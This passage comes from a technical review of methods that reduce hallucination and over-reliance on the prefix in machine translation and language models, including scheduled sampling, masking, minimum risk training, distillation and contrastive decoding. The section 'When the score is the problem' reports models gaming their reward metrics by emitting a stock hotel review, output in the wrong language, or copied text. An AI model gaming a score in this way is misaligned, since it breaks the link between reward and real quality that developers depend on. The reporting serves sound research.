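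A likely reason is that a model can identify a random word as noise and ignore it, whereas "We saw" looks normal. The model can only guard against plausible mistakes by relying a little less on every word. Another of their experiments supports this. They trained on text with plausible mistakes, which the model also had to predict this time, and added to the input a signal that marked the wrong tokens. The signal removed about 40 per cent of the damage, presumably because the model no longer had to discount the correct tokens.

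Yuan and colleagues also had a language model continue human text for 32 tokens, then switched back to the original text. The penalty on the next human token rose by 9.6 when the generating model always chose the most probable token, but by only 6.4 when the 32 tokens were random. Scheduled sampling similarly requires a model to predict the next word of the reference after words it chose itself.

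These results suggest that scheduled sampling reduces a model's reliance on the prefix more than random word dropout does, but also reduces fluency more. They do not show that this trade-off is bad for translation. The models had no source text, so relying less on the prefix could only hurt their output. The replacements also came from a separate, fixed model, whereas in scheduled sampling they come from the model being trained.

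### Deliberately unfluent translations

In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021) avoid the mismatch by corrupting the whole target sentence and training the model to produce the corrupted version. They add a transformed copy of the training data, in which a tag on each source sentence identifies the transformation, so the model can keep normal translation separate. They then train the model further on normal translation alone.

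They tested six transformations on translation between English and each of German, Hebrew and Vietnamese, with 133,000 to 188,000 sentence pairs for each language. The table gives the average BLEU score over the six translation directions.

| Training | Average BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | |
| Copy the source sentence | 27.7 | 0.2 |
| Blank out target words | 27.8 | 0.3 |
| Swap target words at random | 27.9 | 0.4 |
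| Put target words in source order | 27.9 | 0.4 |
| Reverse the target | 28.3 | 0.8 |
| Replace aligned words on both sides | 28.4 | 0.9 |
| Reverse, replace and source order together | 29.1 | 1.6 |

The combination gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points, depending on the direction. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues report a range of 1.1 to 1.9, which matches their figures only if it includes a combination without the source-order task.

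Blanking out words helped much less than reversing or replacing them, but this method differs from the word dropout of Bowman and colleagues, who always trained the model to predict the real word. Here the blanks are also part of the output, so the model must learn to write them at randomly chosen positions, which neither the source nor the prefix can help it predict. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of blanking is weak, but it doesn't show that masking only the prefix would be.

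Replacing words fits the theory well. Nothing in "We found" suggests "chess", so the model has to use the source word "Schach" to predict it. The replacements may also help by training the model on rare words and their translations.

Reversal is harder to explain. Backwards English is unfamiliar but in principle just as predictable, because a sentence has the same probability whether it is calculated word by word from the left or from the right. A model could therefore learn to rely just as heavily on a reversed prefix. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues give a different reason for reversing the target. The influence of the source tends to decline over a translation, and reversal moves the last words to the beginning, where the model uses the source most.

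Their measurements also indicate that the source mattered more. Using relevance propagation, they found that the ordinary model had the lowest source share in every direction and that the model trained on the combined tasks had the highest. The difference was about as large as the one Voita and colleagues obtained by adding real training data. The test sets had only 28 to 48 sentences per language pair. The new models' source sentences also contained the tag for normal translation, and any relevance assigned to the tag counted as source share.

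The gains were largest on kinds of text that the models had not seen in training. The models were trained on talks and tested on texts about computing, law and medicine.

| | Ordinary | Reversed targets | Three tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, English to German | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| Computing, German to English | 6.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Law, English to German | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| Law, German to English | 8.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
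| Medicine, English to German | 9.5 | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| Medicine, German to English | 10.7 | 12.1 | 14.3 |

The rise from 3.0 to 13.2 is large, but 13.2 is still a poor score. About half of the rise did not require unfluent targets, since combining two existing methods that replace random words in the source and the target gave a score of 8.0. Those methods did not always help, and they scored slightly below ordinary training on legal and medical texts translated into English.

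Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations, but they identified these by word overlap. They computed a version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs, and treated any translation scoring below 10 as a hallucination. They then counted the sentences on which one system hallucinated and the other scored at least 20 points higher. In almost every comparison on unfamiliar text, the system trained on the combined tasks had fewer of these hallucinations.

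Low overlap identifies real hallucinations, such as one model's translation of the German for "expiry date" as "dr: why don't you think about this?" But it also flags many other translations, since more than a fifth of all translations scored below 10. For "To Select an Object", the ordinary model wrote "Ein Objekt auszuwählen, um ein Objekt auszuwählen", which counts as a hallucination because it repeats itself, although it is plainly about selecting an object. The count is also based on a form of BLEU, so it is not independent of the rise in BLEU. The method clearly made very bad translations rarer, but it is unknown how many of them had nothing to do with their source.

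The benefit may also shrink as data grows. When the researchers added machine-made training pairs, the gain was between 0.8 and 1.1 points. In a preliminary test with about 4.5 million pairs, the gain was around one point from German to English, and there was none from English to German. This fits the earlier finding that models learn to use the source more as they train on more data, which leaves less for such methods to correct.

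### Target-constrained tuning

Zhang and colleagues applied a masked prefix to Llama 2, the model that had turned a request to say sorry into a chatbot's refusal. Their *target-constrained tuning* runs each training example through the model twice, once with the full reference prefix and once with some of its tokens masked. If $P^f$ and $P^c$ are the model's predictions in these two cases, the loss is

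$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P^f(y_t) - \log P^c(y_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[ D_{KL}(P^f \parallel P^c) + D_{KL}(P^c \parallel P^f) \right]$$

The first two terms are the usual penalties. The bracket contains the KL divergence between the two predictions, measured in both directions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term penalises the model whenever masking changes its prediction, which directly discourages reliance on the masked tokens. If the model gives "him" a probability of 0.8 after "We found" and 0.5 after "We (blank)", the usual penalties are 0.22 and 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and all other words treated as one alternative, the disagreement adds about 0.10. If the source led the model to give "him" a probability of 0.8 in both cases, the extra term would be zero.

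The best results came from masking 15 per cent of the prefix with $\lambda = 0.5$. Training did not converge at higher masking rates. Running every example twice nearly doubles the training time.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tuned the same model with scheduled sampling and with R-Drop, an earlier method that also runs each example twice and penalises disagreement between the runs. R-Drop makes the runs differ by switching off random units in the network, and does not target the prefix. The table gives averages over four translation directions, English to and from German and Chinese, for the versions that adjusted only a small set of added weights.

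| Tuning method | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.88 | 78.53 |
| Scheduled sampling | 21.45 | 78.63 |
| R-Drop | 21.43 | 78.88 |
| Target-constrained | 21.78 | 78.80 |

Target-constrained tuning scores 0.3 BLEU and 0.2 COMET higher than scheduled sampling, and R-Drop scores marginally higher than it on COMET. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues report two different English-to-German scores for ordinary tuning of the same model on the same test set, 20.3 and 18.6, a larger gap than any in the table. R-Drop improves on ordinary tuning by nearly as much without targeting the prefix, so most of the improvement may come from making the model's predictions more stable in general.

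The automatic scores also measure faithfulness only indirectly, so annotators judged translations of 100 sentences. Zhang and colleagues chose the sentences where the untuned model's translation was least similar in meaning to the source. The annotators sorted the faults as follows.

| | Untuned | Ordinary tuning | Target-constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the source | 28 | 15 | 8 |
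| Part of the source omitted | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Extra content added | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| **All hallucinations** | **64** | **21** | **9** |
| Wrong language | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong names, dates or prices | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **All other errors** | **15** | **9** | **8** |

The comparison with the untuned model means little, because the sentences were chosen for that model's poor performance on them and almost any alternative would have looked good. The larger test set they came from had a similar bias, since it was selected for the untuned model's low source contribution.

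The comparison between the two tuned models is fairer because neither was used to choose the sentences. Target-constrained tuning reduced hallucinations from 21 to 9, a drop that chance would not easily explain even in so small a sample. These counts include omissions, which leave out content but add nothing false. Without omissions, hallucinations fell by about the same proportion, from 18 to 8.

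It is unclear whether this led to more mistakes of other kinds, because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, target-constrained tuning produced more errors than ordinary tuning, because its translations were related to the source but sometimes ambiguous. In the detailed counts, however, it produced one fewer error.

This is the best evidence that a disturbed prefix in training makes a large language model more faithful, but the human evaluation omitted scheduled sampling and R-Drop, which is an important gap. If R-Drop had also reduced the hallucinations to about 9, the improvement could not be credited to the masked prefix. However, Zhang and colleagues found a higher source share early in the output than with ordinary tuning, as one would expect if the masking had worked as intended.

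Larger models also gained in automatic scores, but by less. On the same test sets, target-constrained tuning added between 0.5 and 1.4 BLEU to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and between 0.4 and 0.7 to the 13- and 70-billion versions. The larger models had fewer unfaithful translations to correct because the test sets were built around the 7-billion version's weaknesses.

### Masking in general language models

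Researchers have since added masking to the ordinary training of language models. In *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025) masked 15 per cent of the tokens in the training text and still had the model predict every original token. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way on 200 billion tokens, and an identical one without masks.

The masked version correctly retrieved a single fact from a long text 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent for the ordinary version. The effect on unfaithful output was smaller. Three language models judged 100 summaries from each of three collections, and the share without hallucinations was 2 to 9 percentage points higher for the masked version. The largest gain was from 24 to 33 per cent, which means about two-thirds of those summaries still contained a hallucination.

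The masks in this method fall on any part of the text, including what would be the source in a summarising task, so the method does not test reliance on the prefix specifically. The improvement may come from the model learning to search the whole context more selectively, which is how Zhuang and colleagues explain it.

Their method for tuning existing models is closer to target-constrained tuning, since it leaves the question intact and masks only the answer. Each input contains both the masked example and an intact copy. If the intact copy comes first, as their formula suggests, the model can look up the missing words there, so it practises retrieval more than working from a source. Accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 0.72 to 0.81 with 10 per cent of the tokens masked, but fell to 0.71 with 15 per cent, the rate that had worked best for Zhang and colleagues.

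Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, report fewer hallucinations after tuning with noise that adapts to the strength of the signal it disturbs. This is a more general way to make a model robust than disturbing the prefix. Like the R-Drop scores, the result suggests that noise can improve a model even when it does not specifically target the model's earlier output.

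## Can a different training objective reduce the reliance?

Scheduled sampling can teach a model to write "We found found" because it replaces some of the prefix with the model's own words but still takes the next word from the reference. Other methods change the training objective. Some have the model write complete translations and train it on their scores, while others keep the usual word-by-word training and add a penalty meant to strengthen the model's use of the source.

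### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training starts from a model that has already had ordinary training. The model samples several complete translations of a source sentence, and a scoring rule compares each one with the reference. Training then moves probability from the worse candidates to the better ones by minimising the *risk*, the average loss weighted by how likely each candidate is:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} Q(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y), \qquad Q(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \frac{P(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

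Here $S(x)$ is the set of sampled candidates, $y$ is the reference and $\Delta$ is the loss, which is low for a good translation. $Q$ rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favours the more likely candidates. Wang and Sennrich sampled four candidates per sentence and used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score as the loss.

Suppose the model produces two candidates for "Wir haben ihn gefunden". The numbers are invented.

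| Candidate | $Q$ | Loss | $Q$ × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| We have found him | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Do not pass it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The risk is 0.66. If training reverses the two probabilities, it falls to 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54. The direction of each change follows from the slope of the risk:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \log P(\tilde{y} \mid x)} = \alpha\, Q(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\bigl(\Delta(\tilde{y}, y) - \mathcal{R}\bigr)$$

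With $\alpha = 1$, this is −0.144 for the good candidate and +0.144 for the bad one, so training makes the good candidate more likely and the bad one less likely. The sign depends on whether a candidate is better or worse than the average of its group.

The log-probability of a candidate is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted after the model's own earlier tokens. Training therefore lowers the probability of "pass" after "Do not" for this German sentence, a combination that teacher forcing would never present. This removes the mismatch between training and use, at least for the kind of text in the training set. But the model learns a good way to continue from "Do not" only if one of the four candidates contains it.

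### Fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich trained German-English models on medical text and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They started from two ordinary models, one with and one without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a model from being too certain of any token. Two native German speakers judged 500 translations per system at the usual search width of four partial translations, and 200 per system at the other widths.

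| | Hallucinations: width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 | BLEU: width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 28% | 35% | 37% | 8.9 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| + minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% | 9.1 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| With smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% | 10.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| + minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.9 |

Both reductions at width 4 are statistically significant. With only 200 translations, each of the differences at the other widths could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the translations were hallucinations.

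At beam width 1, the ordinary models hallucinated about as rarely as the retrained models did at width 4. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit just by narrowing the search, but output quality would be somewhat lower. With smoothing, the ordinary model scored 10.6 BLEU at width 1, while the retrained model scored 12.0 at width 4.

On medical text, BLEU hardly changed (58.3 to 58.4 without smoothing, and 58.9 to 58.8 with it), so a test on familiar text alone would have shown no reason to use the method. For translation from German to Romansh, a language with little training data, BLEU on unfamiliar text rose by 0.7 with smoothing but by only 0.1 without it.

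Retraining also changed how the model treated unrelated sentences. The ordinary model gave later tokens of a reference and a distractor about the same probability, while the retrained model favoured the reference throughout. Even a small preference at each token can make the model much less likely to choose an output with a bad opening. In the earlier invented example, the reference stayed 16 times as probable as the distractor from the second token onward. If the model instead gives each of the next 18 tokens a probability of 0.50 in the reference and 0.45 in the distractor, the ratio reaches about 107.

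Voita and colleagues did measure reliance. When they forced models to continue unrelated French sentences, the one trained with minimum risk training had the highest source share, ahead of the one trained with target-side word dropout. It was also the only model whose contributions became more concentrated on particular source words when it continued its own translations. Neither they nor Wang and Sennrich measured both source share and hallucinations, so no single experiment shows both changes in the same model.

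There is also some doubt about why the method works. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that the usual approximations may converge on a model that does not minimise the risk, and that some of the gains may come from a more peaked distribution, meaning that the model becomes more confident in its choices. Wang and Sennrich's retrained models did become more confident at later steps, but that would not obviously explain why their confidence rose more for references than for distractors. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) adds, in the method's favour, that sampling several candidates per sentence lets the model explore more alternatives.

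### Margin losses

Miao and colleagues kept teacher forcing and added a penalty based on the margin, the translation model's probability for a word minus a language model's. Their *token-level objective* is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[ -\log p_t + \lambda\,(1-p_t)\,\frac{1-\Delta(t)^5}{2} \right]$$

where $p_t$ is the translation model's probability for the correct word, $\Delta(t)$ is the margin and $\lambda$ is 5 or 8, depending on the language pair. The factor $1-p_t$ reduces the penalty for words the model already predicts well.

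The *sentence-level objective* also ignores a training pair when too many of its words have negative margins. The limit was 30 per cent for English to German and Chinese to English, and 40 per cent for English to French. This rule would exclude the mismatched pair about the twins. The model repeats the check during training, so it can get better at identifying bad pairs.

The BLEU scores show what each step added.

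| | English to German | English to French | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.22 | 41.07 | 25.75 |
| + language model trained alongside | 27.97 | 41.14 | 25.90 |
| + token-level objective | 28.47 | 41.56 | 26.94 |
| + discarding of suspect pairs | 28.58 | 41.70 | 27.25 |
| **Total gain** | **1.36** | **0.63** | **1.50** |

Discarding pairs accounts for 8 to 22 per cent of the total gain, so by this measure most of the improvement did not come from removing bad data. But for English to German, more than half of the gain came from training a language model alongside the translation model, before the margin was used. Sharing parts between the two models may have helped by itself.

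Discarding data accounts for a larger share of the improvement in human ratings. Three annotators scored 100 Chinese-English translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy (how much of the source's meaning they convey). Adequacy rose from 4.04 to 4.12 with the language model, 4.26 with the token-level objective and 4.41 with discarding. Discarding therefore contributed 0.15 of the 0.37-point gain, about as much as the token-level objective. Fluency also rose, from 4.66 to 4.91. In one example, the ordinary model ended a report about two missing tourists with "China said on Tuesday", although the Chinese text doesn't mention Tuesday. The retrained model correctly attributed the information to the Chinese embassy's website.

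It is also unclear whether the rest of the gain came from weaker reliance on the prefix. Miao and colleagues kept the language model fixed while applying the penalty, so the translation model could widen the margin only by giving the correct word a higher probability. Ordinary training also encourages this, and the margin is the same whether the extra probability comes from the source or the prefix.

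The language model also has very little influence on the penalty. For margins between −0.5 and 0.5, the fraction in the formula stays between 0.484 and 0.516. Suppose the translation model gives the correct word a probability of 0.40. The penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.298 if the language model gives that word 0.05, and 0.300 if it gives 0.60, even though the higher probability should be a sign of over-reliance.

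Miao and colleagues tried a version in which the penalty falls steadily as the margin grows, so that the language model counts for more. On Chinese to English it scored 26.13, well below the 26.94 of the chosen version. When they removed the factor $1-p_t$ and kept the margin, the score was 25.85, slightly lower than with no penalty. These results suggest that much of the improvement came from extra attention to poorly learned words. Replacing the fraction with a constant would test this, but they do not report doing so.

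Discarding bad pairs may itself weaken reliance on the prefix, since mismatched pairs reward a model for ignoring the source.

### Training on attribution scores

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) added an attribution score to the training objective. They used integrated gradients, which estimates each token's influence from how the prediction changes as the input moves from blank to complete. The full method was too slow for training, so they approximated it in a single step.

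Their penalty is the *entropy* of the scores given to the source tokens, which is high when the scores are spread evenly. If four source words each receive a quarter of the credit, the entropy is 1.39. If one receives 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it is 0.59. The penalty therefore encourages the model to draw each word of the translation from a few source words. It does not affect how much credit goes to the source as a whole, so it addresses reliance on the prefix only indirectly.

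Tang and colleagues chose entropy because it averaged 3.91 in a Romanian-English model's bad translations and 3.51 in its good ones. Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which hallucinations draw on a few source tokens and stay fixed on them. Penalizing spread-out scores could make such hallucinations worse.

The reported improvement is very large. The new model's BLEU score was 38.25, compared with 28.90 for a model given the same amount of further ordinary training. On the 567 sentences whose original translations people had scored below 25 out of 100, which the team treated as hallucinations, BLEU rose from 10.71 to 24.46. One of those original translations had turned a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical into a clause from a European directive. In the new model's translation, "the journalist Ludmila Gorbul founded regular publication on Romanian language".

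However, BLEU also rose by 9.6 points on sentences whose original translations people had scored above 85, even though those translations contained few hallucinations. The way the team computed BLEU may explain this. Without reference translations, they used Google Translate to turn the English back into Romanian and compared the result with the source. Word-for-word translations tend to score well on this comparison, and a model trained to follow a few source words at a time may well translate more literally.

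### On-policy distillation

Since 2025, many developers have used *on-policy distillation* to train models on the models' own output. A smaller model, the student, writes a complete answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, provides its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) places the method in the same line of work as scheduled sampling and sequence-level training. On-policy distillation avoids scheduled sampling's mismatch, because after "We found" a good teacher would give "him" a high probability, whatever the third word of the reference is.

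*Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model that summarises recordings. The student received the audio, while the teacher, GPT-4o, received a transcript. A final stage of preference training trained the student to favour whichever of two of its own summaries GPT-4.1 judged better. GPT-4.1 also gave the scores below, on a scale from 1 to 7.

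| | In-house meetings | Public meetings | Multilingual recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 4.97 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| + on-policy distillation | 6.05 | 5.75 | 4.93 |
| + preference training | 6.36 | 6.26 | 5.74 |

Distillation raised two of the three scores but made hallucinations more frequent. The model repeatedly wrote "How to Get Away" when asked to list the television shows mentioned in a conversation. Ling and colleagues report that preference training reduced such errors, but they give no counts. GPT-4.1 also chose the examples for preference training, so the higher scores after that stage are not independent evidence.

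The teacher could reward the student for repeating itself because it reads the student's prefix and can also rely on it too much. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) tested this by collecting answers in which a student had fallen into a loop, cutting each one off 200 tokens after the repetition began, and letting the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue. The teacher continued the repetition in 93 per cent of cases. A case study in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the teacher can assign high probability to looping text.

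Teacher models also struggle with mistakes that read normally. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher became much less likely to reach the right answer when it had to continue from a longer stretch of a student's failed reasoning. The paper therefore trained on the student's whole response when it had succeeded, but only on the opening when it had failed.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, describe students whose answers suddenly became so long and repetitive during training that most hit the length limit. They blame an objective that implicitly favours such text, and their stabilised version improved results on mathematics by 7.2 per cent on average. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) instead traces the growth in length to the teacher and student using different tokens to mark the end of an answer. If so, the loops would be weaker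 evidence of reliance on the prefix than they seem.

### When the score is the problem

Reinforcement learning, which includes minimum risk training, uses a score instead of a teacher. This avoids a teacher's errors, but the result depends on what the score measures. In an extreme case, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied minimum risk training to an English-German model, using the trained metric BLEURT as the score. BLEURT rose by 15 per cent and BLEU fell to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

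The model had trained on its own prefixes throughout, so exposure bias cannot explain why it ignored the source. Hotel reviews were common in its original training data and happened to score highly on the metric. Training on COMET did not cause a collapse, but it lowered BLEU by 15 per cent.

Larger models can also exploit the scores they are trained on. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter translation model, with GRPO, which samples a group of outputs (here eight) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They scored the outputs with a metric that does not use a reference translation. After training, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 per cent, because the metric did not take the output's language into account.

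A language check brought this down to 3.96 per cent, but the translations were still too long, at 79 tokens on average against 62 in the references. The team then rewarded *word alignment*, the extent to which words in the source and the translation match each other:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of translated words with a match in the source, and $R$ is the share of source words with a match in the translation. "We have found him" matches "Wir haben ihn gefunden" completely and scores 1. Adding "in the end" leaves three of seven words without a match, which lowers $P$ to 0.57 and the score to 0.73. The total reward is 20 times this score plus a quality score that runs from −25 to 0, so the three added words lower this part of the reward by about 5.5 points.

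With this addition, the average length fell to 65 tokens. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, annotators preferred the new model in 42 per cent of cases and the original in 24 per cent. For English to Kannada, they preferred the new model in 51 per cent and the original in 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not count hallucinations, so the evidence that added content became rarer is indirect.

Summaries offer even more room for unsupported text. *MaxIM* (2026) considers a summariser rewarded only for helping to predict some later outcome. If a few words carry all the useful information, the reward does not depend on the rest of the summary. Such training usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its original language model, which favours filling the remaining space with fluent, likely phrases that need no basis in the source. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing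 Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that two people read 200 summaries from a model rewarded for covering the right topics and did not find it repeating topic words excessively, which would have been an easy way to raise the reward. They did not check whether the summaries were faithful to the documents.

Rewarding faithfulness directly can raise the faithfulness score while making the answers worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested this on models that answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model judged to be supported. With GRPO, that share rose from 87.1 to 98.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The proportion of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent, and a measure of correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copying uses the source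 heavily, so a higher source share would have made this training look successful.

Penalising copying led the model to decline 64.5 per cent of the questions. Pham and colleagues then rewarded each sentence separately, and only if the model had written it itself, the passages supported it, and it added information beyond the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the share of self-written sentences that were unsupported by a median of 38 per cent and increased the number of supported ones by 46 per cent. Human annotators who checked Llama 3.1 on 250 questions also found that unsupported sentences fell, from 33.2 per cent before training to 24.8 per cent after.

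This is the clearest recent evidence that training a model on its own output can make it more faithful to its input, although the team did not measure reliance on the prefix. The method also made models less likely to decline to answer, even when the passages did not contain an answer.

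## Can the reliance be corrected during generation, without retraining?

All the remedies so far change the model, which takes training data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how it picks each word. In the most common version, *contrastive decoding*, the model makes every prediction twice, once with the source and once with the source missing or damaged. The method then lowers the scores of words that are about as likely both times, because the source can't be the reason for choosing them.

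### Subtracting the prediction made without the source

Ordinary decoding looks for a translation $y$ that is probable given the source $x$. Zhang and colleagues look instead for one with high *mutual information* with the source, which measures how much more often the two go together than they would by chance:

$$\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

The two sides are equal because $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. A stock phrase that is as likely without the source as with it scores zero. Each term on the right is a sum over tokens, so the model can do the subtraction one token at a time. With a weight $a$ on the second term, the score of a token is

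$$s(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - a \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Setting $a$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Zhang and colleagues had their best results at around 0.5.

Bayes' theorem offers another way to read the score. For a complete translation, and leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate,

$$\log P(y \mid x) - a \log P(y) = (1-a)\log P(y \mid x) + a \log P(x \mid y)$$

The last probability is the probability of the source given the translation, so the penalty favours translations from which a reader could work out the source. The output "Sorry, I'm just an AI", for example, would reveal little about the Chinese sentence that prompted it.

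Zhang and colleagues drew partly on *context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). This method applies the same subtraction to models that answer from supplied text, making the second prediction without that text.

Suppose the chatbot has written "Sorry" and is choosing its next word. The probabilities are invented, and $a$ is 0.5.

| Next token | With the source | Without it | Score |
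|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| "say" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| A junk token | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 2.30 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "I'm". The subtraction ranks "say" above "I'm", as intended, but ranks the junk token above both. The model gives that token a near-zero probability with the source and an even lower one without it, and the score rises with the ratio of the first to the second, which is 100,000 to 1.

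Most versions therefore add a *plausibility cutoff*. A token $w$ stays in the running only if

$$p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \ge \beta \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. The cutoff here is 0.05, so the junk token is excluded and "say" is chosen. Zhang and colleagues' formula has no cutoff, which may be one reason their output became ungrammatical when they raised the penalty.

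The cutoff also limits what the method can repair. Once the model gives one token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the subtraction changes nothing. Snel and Oh found that a model's uncertainty is typically high at the first token of an unsupported passage and much lower afterwards. A method with a cutoff is therefore most likely to correct an error at its start. If it fails to do so there, the cutoff may prevent it from changing the fluent continuation.

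### Subtracting a random source

An encoder-decoder translation model always has a source during training, so its predictions without one may not mean much. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, give the model a different source instead, a random sentence $x'$ from the same document. A hallucination that has nothing to do with the real source should be about as likely with the random one. Their score subtracts the probabilities themselves and takes the logarithm afterwards:

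$$s(y_t) = \log\left[\,p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\,\right]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.7. If the tokens in the example above had the same probabilities with the random source as with no source, the brackets would contain 0.08 for "I'm", 0.286 for "say" and 0.001 for the junk token. This version needs no cutoff, since subtracting a probability can only lower a token's score. But the bracket can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the search has to rule such tokens out.

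Sennrich and colleagues tested this on the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100, a model that translates directly between 100 languages. They covered 57 translation directions, most of them between languages with little training data. Their main score was chrF2, which compares the character sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. They used a score below 10 as a rough sign of hallucination. They counted a translation as a loop if its most repeated four-word sequence occurred at least two more times than the source's most repeated one.

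| | Ordinary decoding | Random source | Random source and wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations with chrF2 below 10 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Repetitive loops | 9.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Outputs wrongly in English, of 57,684 | 260 | 375 | 88 |
| Average chrF2, all directions | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Average chrF2, English with German and French | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

In the middle column, the number of very bad translations falls by two-thirds and average quality rises slightly. The last row shows a loss because translations between English and German or French never scored below 10 even without the correction, so it had no failures to repair and could only make good translations worse.

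The random-source subtraction increased one kind of failure, output in English, from 260 cases to 375, presumably because an English paraphrase depends on the source and so is not penalized. To prevent this, the team added a second subtraction, in which the model receives the real source but is told to translate it into the wrong language. The last column shows the results with both subtractions.

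The result hardly depended on which random sentence the model got. Over three repetitions with different random sentences, the average chrF2 varied by about 0.01, and using three random sentences at once instead of one raised it by only 0.1.

Sennrich and colleagues also explain why they did not rely on BLEU, on which the gain was only 0.2 points. BLEU penalizes a test set's translations if they are too short overall. Hallucinations tend to be too long, so a few of them can offset short translations elsewhere and prevent the penalty.

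### Subtracting a model that barely sees the source

Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, keep the real source but weaken the cross-attention signal through which the model uses it. Dale and colleagues had shown that this makes a translation model hallucinate. Waldendorf and colleagues induce hallucination deliberately, because a model that hallucinates readily will assign high probability to the words that should be penalized.

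They compared several ways of building the second model, using M2M-100 in 21 translation directions. The table shows COMET scores for the 1.2-billion-parameter version, separately for sentences on which ordinary decoding hallucinated and for the rest. The averages exclude the two directions involving Pashto, which had far more hallucinations than the others.

| What the method subtracts | Hallucinated sentences | Other sentences |
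|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 | 80.8 |
| Same model, cross-attention reduced to 1% | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Same model, no source at all | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Same model, most-attended source token hidden | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| Same model, attention spread evenly over the source | 57.4 | 78.0 |
| A smaller model with the full source | 54.2 | 71.8 |

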